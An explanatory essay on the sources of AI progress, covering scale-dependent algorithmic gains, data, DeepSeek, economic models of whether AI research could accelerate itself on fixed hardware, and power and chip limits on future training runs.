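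*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware design, for example by writing software for new kinds of chips before they are widely available. Chip makers do respond to demand, as Nvidia did when it added Tensor Cores after neural networks had become a large business. But unproven ideas, which suffer most from the problem Hooker describes, have no business behind them yet, so they benefit least from this. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress, because it concentrates effort on methods that researchers can use right away.

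### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the value of better software depends on hardware. They wanted to know what produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They replaced the parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

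Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. The comparison also included the switch to the transformer from the older *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed only 7.9 times less. Published estimates for things the team didn't test, such as better training data, raise the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

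The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. In each case the loss fell towards a floor of about 1.9, which reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, and the distance from the floor shrank as a power of the compute *C*:

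$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.067}$$

Ten times the compute brings a transformer about 19% closer to the floor and an LSTM about 14% closer. To match the transformer's improvement, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute (10 to the power 0.093/0.067), so the gap widens with scale. An early-style transformer, without four of the changes made since 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the newer transformer's 0.093, so those changes together gave roughly the same benefit at every size.

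Extending these lines to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352-fold, Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's rule for dividing the compute budget for another 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on the amount of compute, make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

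Those large numbers come from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the study, objected that it projected its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with better settings. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

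In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more secure than the estimate of the total gain. It may even understate how much of the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each word, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain was larger and kept growing with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

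### What happens to effective compute

The usual formula multiplies physical compute by a single number for algorithmic efficiency. If the value of a method depends on scale, that number becomes a function of compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = A(C) \times C$$

Suppose a developer trains a transformer, then trains another with the same method and ten times the compute. An LSTM would need 24 times as much compute to match the second transformer as to match the first, so effective compute, measured against the LSTM, has risen 24-fold. Anyone who assumes that efficiency doesn't vary with scale will attribute a factor of 10 to hardware and the other 2.4 to new software, even though the software hasn't changed.

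The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get bigger every year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for a developer who already uses transformers and can't get more hardware.

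Some of what studies have counted as software progress therefore came from using bigger machines. The earlier estimate that software supplied around half of the growth in effective compute doesn't separate out this part. Using figures from the earlier version of the study, Forethought calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the progress that would have remained comes from the transformer. Without another discovery of that size, progress on fixed hardware would be even slower.

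The payoff reading now looks partly right. Many improvements help at any scale, but most of those are small. The largest known improvement in language modelling had the same effect as using hundreds of times as much compute, but only for people who were already using a lot of it.

### What did the discoveries cost?

An improvement that helps only on a large machine might still take little compute to discover. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide algorithmic advances into *compute-dependent* ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and *compute-independent* ones, which help about equally at any scale. They note that researchers may well identify a compute-dependent advance in small experiments.

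They estimate from published results that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture of experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances saved much less. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, a way of representing word order, each saved a factor of about 1.7. Henry Josephson, one of the team, wrote in a guest essay for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances might account for 99% of the total gain so far. Nearly all of the compute-dependent advances are the transformer and its descendants.

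The team's own experiments give less support to the division between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about as efficient as the unmodified version. The methods did better at the larger size, as the division predicts, but gave no benefit at either. Three supposedly compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain on the smaller model and only 1.8-fold on the larger one, so their value also seemed to depend on scale, shrinking as the model grew. We can't infer much from two model sizes and short training runs about what happens at the scale of GPT-4.

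Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured more directly how much compute it takes to discover better methods. He listed 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute used in each original paper's experiments. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, and the team ran them on one machine with eight GPUs. At the rental price and utilisation used earlier, that much compute would now cost less than $100.

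A team with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs could have developed about half of the 36 innovations, and about half needed no more compute than training GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Barnett's example is ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, whose developers tested it on machines with a combined peak speed of about 50 H100s.

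Barnett counts only published experiments, so the figures omit failed attempts, early explorations, and most of the later work that checked whether an innovation held up in larger models. The transformer's total also omits the work on LSTMs and other designs that led to it. On the other hand, the researchers were not trying to save compute and might have managed with less.

Most of the money may go to testing ideas at large scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. A laboratory might have a hundred promising ideas from small experiments and need expensive runs to find the few worth keeping. This would explain how a famous method can have cost so little even though OpenAI spent billions of dollars on research compute in a single year, with only about a tenth of it going to final training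 runs.

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that large experiments are so important. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can now afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small next to GPT-4's training run, but almost no one could have run it a few years earlier.

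Barnett's data fit Josephson's reply. Among innovations that involved a significant amount of calculation, the FLOP used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the price-performance of hardware grew only about 1.3-fold. If the growth in FLOP continued at that rate until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.2 million at the prices used earlier. But this growth doesn't prove that innovations need more and more calculation, because researchers with more GPUs run bigger experiments, and some of them would have reached the same result with less.

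More compute can also make up for a lack of skill. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. At current scales, even a badly built transformer would outperform an LSTM by so much that its inventor would almost certainly notice. On a small machine, the same researcher might see a modest gain, attribute it to poor settings in the LSTM, and move on.

Researchers can invent good methods without ever-increasing hardware, as the transformer shows, so the discovery reading is too strong if it means that they can't. There is better support for the weaker claim that researchers with more hardware can find out sooner which inventions matter, though no study has measured how much sooner.

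### Better data as hidden progress

Models also improve because developers train them on better text. Epoch AI takes its case for the importance of data from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on messy text from the web, but now they filter it heavily and add a lot of text that other models have generated for training. They also buy data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic is in the billions.

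Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate improvements in model design from improvements in training text. They trained small models on different combinations of designs and text, using one published design and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while newer designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so either improvement could help without the other.

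This experiment used fixed amounts of compute, so it is good evidence that software in the broad sense can advance without bigger training runs. The joint improvement was about 1.6-fold a year, much slower than the threefold that Ho and colleagues estimated, but it would still compound to a factor of 15 over six years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that automated researchers could make such progress by training models on different data and seeing which did best.

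The gain may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that a small model benefits from carefully selected training data because it can't absorb much, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger and messier collection. They think newer designs helped mainly by letting developers use more compute. Training on many more chips can fail because memory runs out or the weight adjustments become unstable, and many design changes prevented such failures. Such a change might show no benefit in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP but still be essential at 10²⁵.

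Data can also depend on hardware indirectly, since it takes hardware to train and run a large model that generates artificial text for a smaller one. Still, Epoch AI notes that AI systems became more capable over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

### DeepSeek under chip limits

People most often cite DeepSeek as evidence against the need for more hardware. The Chinese company built DeepSeek-V3 while United States export rules limited its access to the best chips, yet the model matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model with about a tenth of the GPU-hours. That ratio probably exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, and some people doubt the company's figures, but even a much smaller saving would be impressive.

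Three of the methods behind V3 save different resources. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces the calculation for each word. Sanderson and colleagues report that an earlier DeepSeek model of this type performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model while using 40% of the compute. *Multi-head latent attention* compresses the information the model keeps about earlier words, so the model needs less memory. *Mixed-precision training* does much of the arithmetic with fewer bits, which makes each chip faster. A company short of chips has good reason to work on all three.

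DeepSeek drew on discoveries made elsewhere. Barnett lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 and attributes only 5 to the company, and even that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The idea of a mixture of experts dates back to 1991. Laboratories with more hardware had already done many of the experiments, and DeepSeek could read the results.

Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips were. He would have had little reason to complain if clever software had made up for the missing chips. The remark suggests that DeepSeek would have done more with more hardware, and that efficiency was a second-best solution.

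DeepSeek also had a lot of compute for a company described as constrained. V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which at 25% utilisation is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly five million times the compute used to train AlexNet. That figure excludes the company's other research. If the final run made up the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 12 to 23 million GPU-hours in total.

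People who study these limits disagree about whether export controls will slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett thinks the controls are unlikely to slow it, because those countries already have enough chips for most of the experiments. Josephson expects them to slow it, because they make it harder to find and confirm the advances that work best at scale, including the ones DeepSeek relied on. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can come close to the leaders with much less hardware, but not how far a team would get with eight GPUs and nobody else's results to build on.

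## Could AI keep advancing if the amount of hardware were fixed?

Nobody has seen what would happen to AI progress if the amount of hardware stopped growing. The simplest guess is that researchers would keep finding better methods and data, but more slowly each year as the easy improvements ran out. AI systems that do research could change this. Suppose a software improvement lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers might find the next improvement sooner, which would let the laboratory run even more of them. In a *software-only intelligence explosion*, this loop keeps speeding up AI progress while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

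The main objection is that research also needs experiments, which require compute. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people use today, most would be waiting to run experiments. So progress would depend heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists use a *production function* to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. Tom Davidson, who doubts that AI research needs large experiments, applies a standard one to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

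$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *Y* is the pace of software progress. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The number *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the *elasticity of substitution*, which is

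$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the use of the other.

Davidson's main example keeps compute fixed at *K* = 1, with *α* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.2. Today's labour is *L* = 1, which gives a pace of 1. With ten times as much labour,

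$$Y = \left(0.5 + 0.5 \times 10^{-0.2}\right)^{-5} \approx 2.8$$

A thousand times as much labour gives a pace of about 10. As labour grows further, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the pace cannot exceed 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. The table shows how these results change with *ρ*.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
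| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

With ten times the labour, the elasticity makes only a modest difference. It matters much more once AI has multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

The ceiling limits how fast software improves but doesn't limit how good it can eventually get. A year of progress at 32 times today's pace would change AI enormously, even though *ρ* = −0.2 counts as a bottleneck in the formula.

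### Do factories tell us anything about AI research?

Epoch AI used evidence from the rest of the economy to argue that the bottleneck is tight. In a passage that Davidson quotes, it acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of *σ* for AI research, but said that inputs are often complementary in other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that *σ* between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that an elasticity this low would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure, but his version of the formula caps the pace at about six times today's. The other economic estimates he mentions imply caps between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace.

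Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data behind them, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. The median guess was six times. The survey is small and speculative, but the estimates don't measure the effect of better researchers at all.

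Elasticities estimated over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that a sudden influx of workers can't do much with the existing machines, but that over time companies invent ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding new ways to do research requires experiments, since the AIs would have to wait for those to finish.

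Davidson's preferred range for *ρ*, from −0.2 to 0, relies mostly on his judgement about the ceiling. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress at least ten times as fast, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't make it 30 times as fast. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. Most of the economic estimates imply a lower ceiling, so he rejects them for AI research. But someone who believes experiments are the bottleneck will find a low ceiling plausible, and Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably defend one.

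A better argument is that researchers use compute to run experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and the number of experiments could then both grow while the hardware stayed fixed.

A sceptic can reply that progress depends on the number of *near-frontier* experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. Software gains don't increase that number, because the experiments have to keep up with the best models. Davidson again answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago.

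This answer is weaker than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the algorithmic progress researchers have measured came from using methods at larger scales. The discovery of new methods could have slowed while larger training runs kept the measured rate up. The number of researchers also rose quickly, which could have made up for having fewer large experiments.

Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without any more hardware.

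### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from AI companies instead of factories. They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher. How much more depends on *σ*:

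$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee is multiplied by 2 to the power *σ*, so it stays the same if *σ* is 0 and rises sixfold if *σ* is 2.58.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from financial statements and estimated others from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used cloud rental rates for the GPUs that each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

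With raw compute as the input, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

$$E = x \times \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{training compute}}$$

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, *x* is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments also rose.

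The same spending can support both answers because raw compute and near-frontier experiments had very different prices. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth of what it was while the largest training run grows 100-fold, so an experiment the size of the largest run costs ten times as much. Suppose companies also spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If researchers just need FLOP, companies are buying much more of something that got cheaper, which suggests that they can easily substitute it for labour. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, companies are spending more on something that got more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

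Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The ratio comes from a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. It conflicts with the estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

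If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, it wouldn't distort the estimates, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But the estimates could be badly off if the true ratio changed over time. The near-frontier estimate is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so Whitfill and Wu can't observe how companies adjusted it.

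They report that raw compute was a substitute for labour in every check. But changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the estimate to 0.89, which would make the two weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out complements either. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all the checks. An elasticity of 0.89 would still allow progress at roughly 300 times today's pace in Davidson's version of the formula, so weak complementarity might not matter until very late.

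### When does progress speed itself up?

A high ceiling on the pace of research isn't enough for an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find. To include this, Whitfill and Wu put the production function inside a standard economic model of discovery:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *A* with a dot over it is its rate of increase. *F* is the research effort that compute and labour produce together, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for waste when many researchers work at once. The exponent *φ* describes how past progress affects further progress. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

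In this model, AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the number of AI researchers that fit on the fixed chips grows in proportion to *A*. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions, where *γ* is the weight on compute that Davidson calls *α*:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| *σ* below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| *σ* equal to 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 |
| *σ* above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

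When *σ* is below 1, compute caps research effort, so progress can speed up only if each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. But if that were true, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Software would still improve without an explosion. If *φ* is 0 and research effort stays at its cap, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, the yearly percentage gain is a tenth of what it was. So AI would keep advancing on fixed hardware, but more and more slowly.

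The case where *σ* equals 1 has no ceiling, but fixed compute can still prevent an explosion. The condition can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the *return to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, with central values ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Whether these are high enough depends on *γ*.

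Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the weight on compute at only 0.2. They assumed that *σ* is 1, in which case each input's weight should equal its share of costs, and found that about 80% of the value added by US research companies goes to employees' pay. They then compared the model with counts of AI papers and patents and with benchmark scores, some of which go back five decades. The model fits fairly well and helps explain why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. But computing power and the number of computer scientists both grew over the period, so a reasonable fit doesn't show what would happen if only one of them grew. Their index of benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers and patents. They suggest that AI's growing share of all computing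 could explain the faster growth.

If *γ* is 0.2, the return to research has to exceed 1.25, and the estimate for language models does. But AI companies spend a much larger share of their money on compute than ordinary research companies do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that makes labour's weight a third, the return has to exceed 3. None of the central estimates comes close, so the absence of a hard ceiling gives little reason to expect an explosion.

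All this assumes that better software produces more AI researchers but no more experiments. If Davidson is right that it reduces the compute needed for both, *A* multiplies both inputs. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the elasticity, so the condition is always *φ* + *λ* > 1. This is equivalent to a return to research above 1, which most of the published central estimates satisfy.

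If researchers need near-frontier experiments, software gains don't help in this way, because they make the experiments and the largest training run more efficient by the same factor. The number of experiments stays the same, so the elasticity matters again. Much of the disagreement about *σ* is therefore about how large a useful experiment has to be. The transformer's growing advantage at scale suggests that small experiments can mislead researchers about which methods are best. But AI researchers might get better at extrapolating from small runs, which would raise *x*, and with it the number of useful experiments, without new chips.

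### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. They ask whether the current loop is strong enough for progress to speed up with compute and human labour held fixed, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their condition multiplies three effects:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI capability on research effort}\\ &\quad\times \text{effect of efficiency on AI capability} > 1\end{aligned}$$

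They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they assume that an equal rise in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points. The condition then holds if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

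They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using a more recent Claude model, and spreading that gain over the 16 points gives the 9% estimate. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

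This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research inputs grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1. That lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes human tasks rather than research as a whole. If labour has a weight of one third and *σ* is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point. Their view that the loop is still too weak is therefore reasonable, though they expect it to strengthen as AI improves.

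An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute, reducing the compute for the improvable part to zero only doubles overall efficiency. After that, progress depends entirely on the other part.

Tadepalli builds a more detailed model of AI doing research. In it, *capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so AI does less work on each.

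Tadepalli bases his estimate of how fast AI capability grows on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length has recently doubled about every four months, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He estimates efficiency gains mainly from how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen.

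An explosion requires the returns on capability and efficiency to both exceed 1. Tadepalli's baseline values are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. To allow for uncertainty, he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

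The estimated return for efficiency is very close to the threshold. It is the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). If research inputs grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would fall to 0.84. Better measurements of efficiency alone would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion.

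This model uses compute only to run AI researchers and, as Tadepalli acknowledges, leaves out the compute needed for experiments. His 49% therefore describes what AI labour could do if experiments were never in short supply, so it can't be used to answer Epoch AI's objection.

### What experiments could settle it?

An AI company could test this most directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing how much progress they make. Randomising would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which companies chose their own staff and chips for reasons that may also have affected their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial, which they note would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice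 the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could show which input is scarcer today, but not much about the elasticity. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises the pace by 33% if *σ* is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference too small for any manager to judge. A thousandfold increase in labour would separate the two cases easily, because the pace would be 2 times today's in the first and 32 times in the second. Nobody can hire a thousand times as many people for a trial, but a company could come closer to that by using AI systems as researchers on a small project. It would have to count the compute that runs them separately from the compute they use for experiments.

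METR published an experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns to spending on it fell much more slowly than for the agents.

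More labour from current AI systems therefore ran into diminishing returns quickly, at least on a task that people had already worked on heavily. The result doesn't show that compute was the bottleneck, because METR counted the cost of running the agents together with the cost of their experiments. The agents may have run out of good ideas instead. The curve also comes from a single run.

A different experiment could test whether researchers need near-frontier runs. One group could choose the best of several new methods using only small training runs, while another used large ones, and a final large run could show which group had chosen better. If small runs led to nearly as good choices, a fixed stock of chips would allow many more useful experiments than the near-frontier estimate implies. Only a few companies could afford the final run at the scale of the best current models.

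Companies could also publish how they divide their research compute. On fixed hardware, a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests it found extra AI labour more valuable than the uses it gave up, although the share may have started tiny. If companies later moved chips back to experiments while their AI researchers were still improving, that would suggest compute had become the bottleneck.

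## How long can the supply of compute keep growing?

The world is unlikely to stop making AI chips suddenly, so a fixed stock of hardware is an extreme case. Slower growth is more plausible, and it may have started. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still a doubling every nine months. How long this growth can continue depends mostly on electric power, chip factories, memory and money.

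### How large could a training run be in 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, they would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. For each resource that might limit this growth, Epoch AI estimated how much one developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow.

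| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words, or the equivalent in images and sound) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps that must happen in order | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

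Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. But its estimates span wide ranges, and at the low end, the power available at a single site would allow a run only a twentieth of that size.

A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also projects that the trends will continue. It lists chip or energy shortages, a loss of investor confidence, and tight regulation as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

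### Electric power

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 GPUs. Each one draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. By 2030, though, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

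$$27 \text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6 \text{ GW}$$

For comparison, all the data centres in the United States used about 20 GW on average in 2024. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later gave a similar estimate of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs of 2030.

A data centre can draw this power from the grid, if the local utility has enough to spare, or from a power station nearby. Both can be slow. The most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build. Operators of existing stations have usually committed their output to other customers, and deals for the rest can end in disputes. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the company was avoiding its share of the grid's costs.

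So far, developers have found power faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, when it projected that the capacity of American AI data centres would grow about 47% a year. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects to pass 10 GW in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI puts the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW. At the same pace, a single site would grow from that size to 5 GW, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for 2030, in less than two years.

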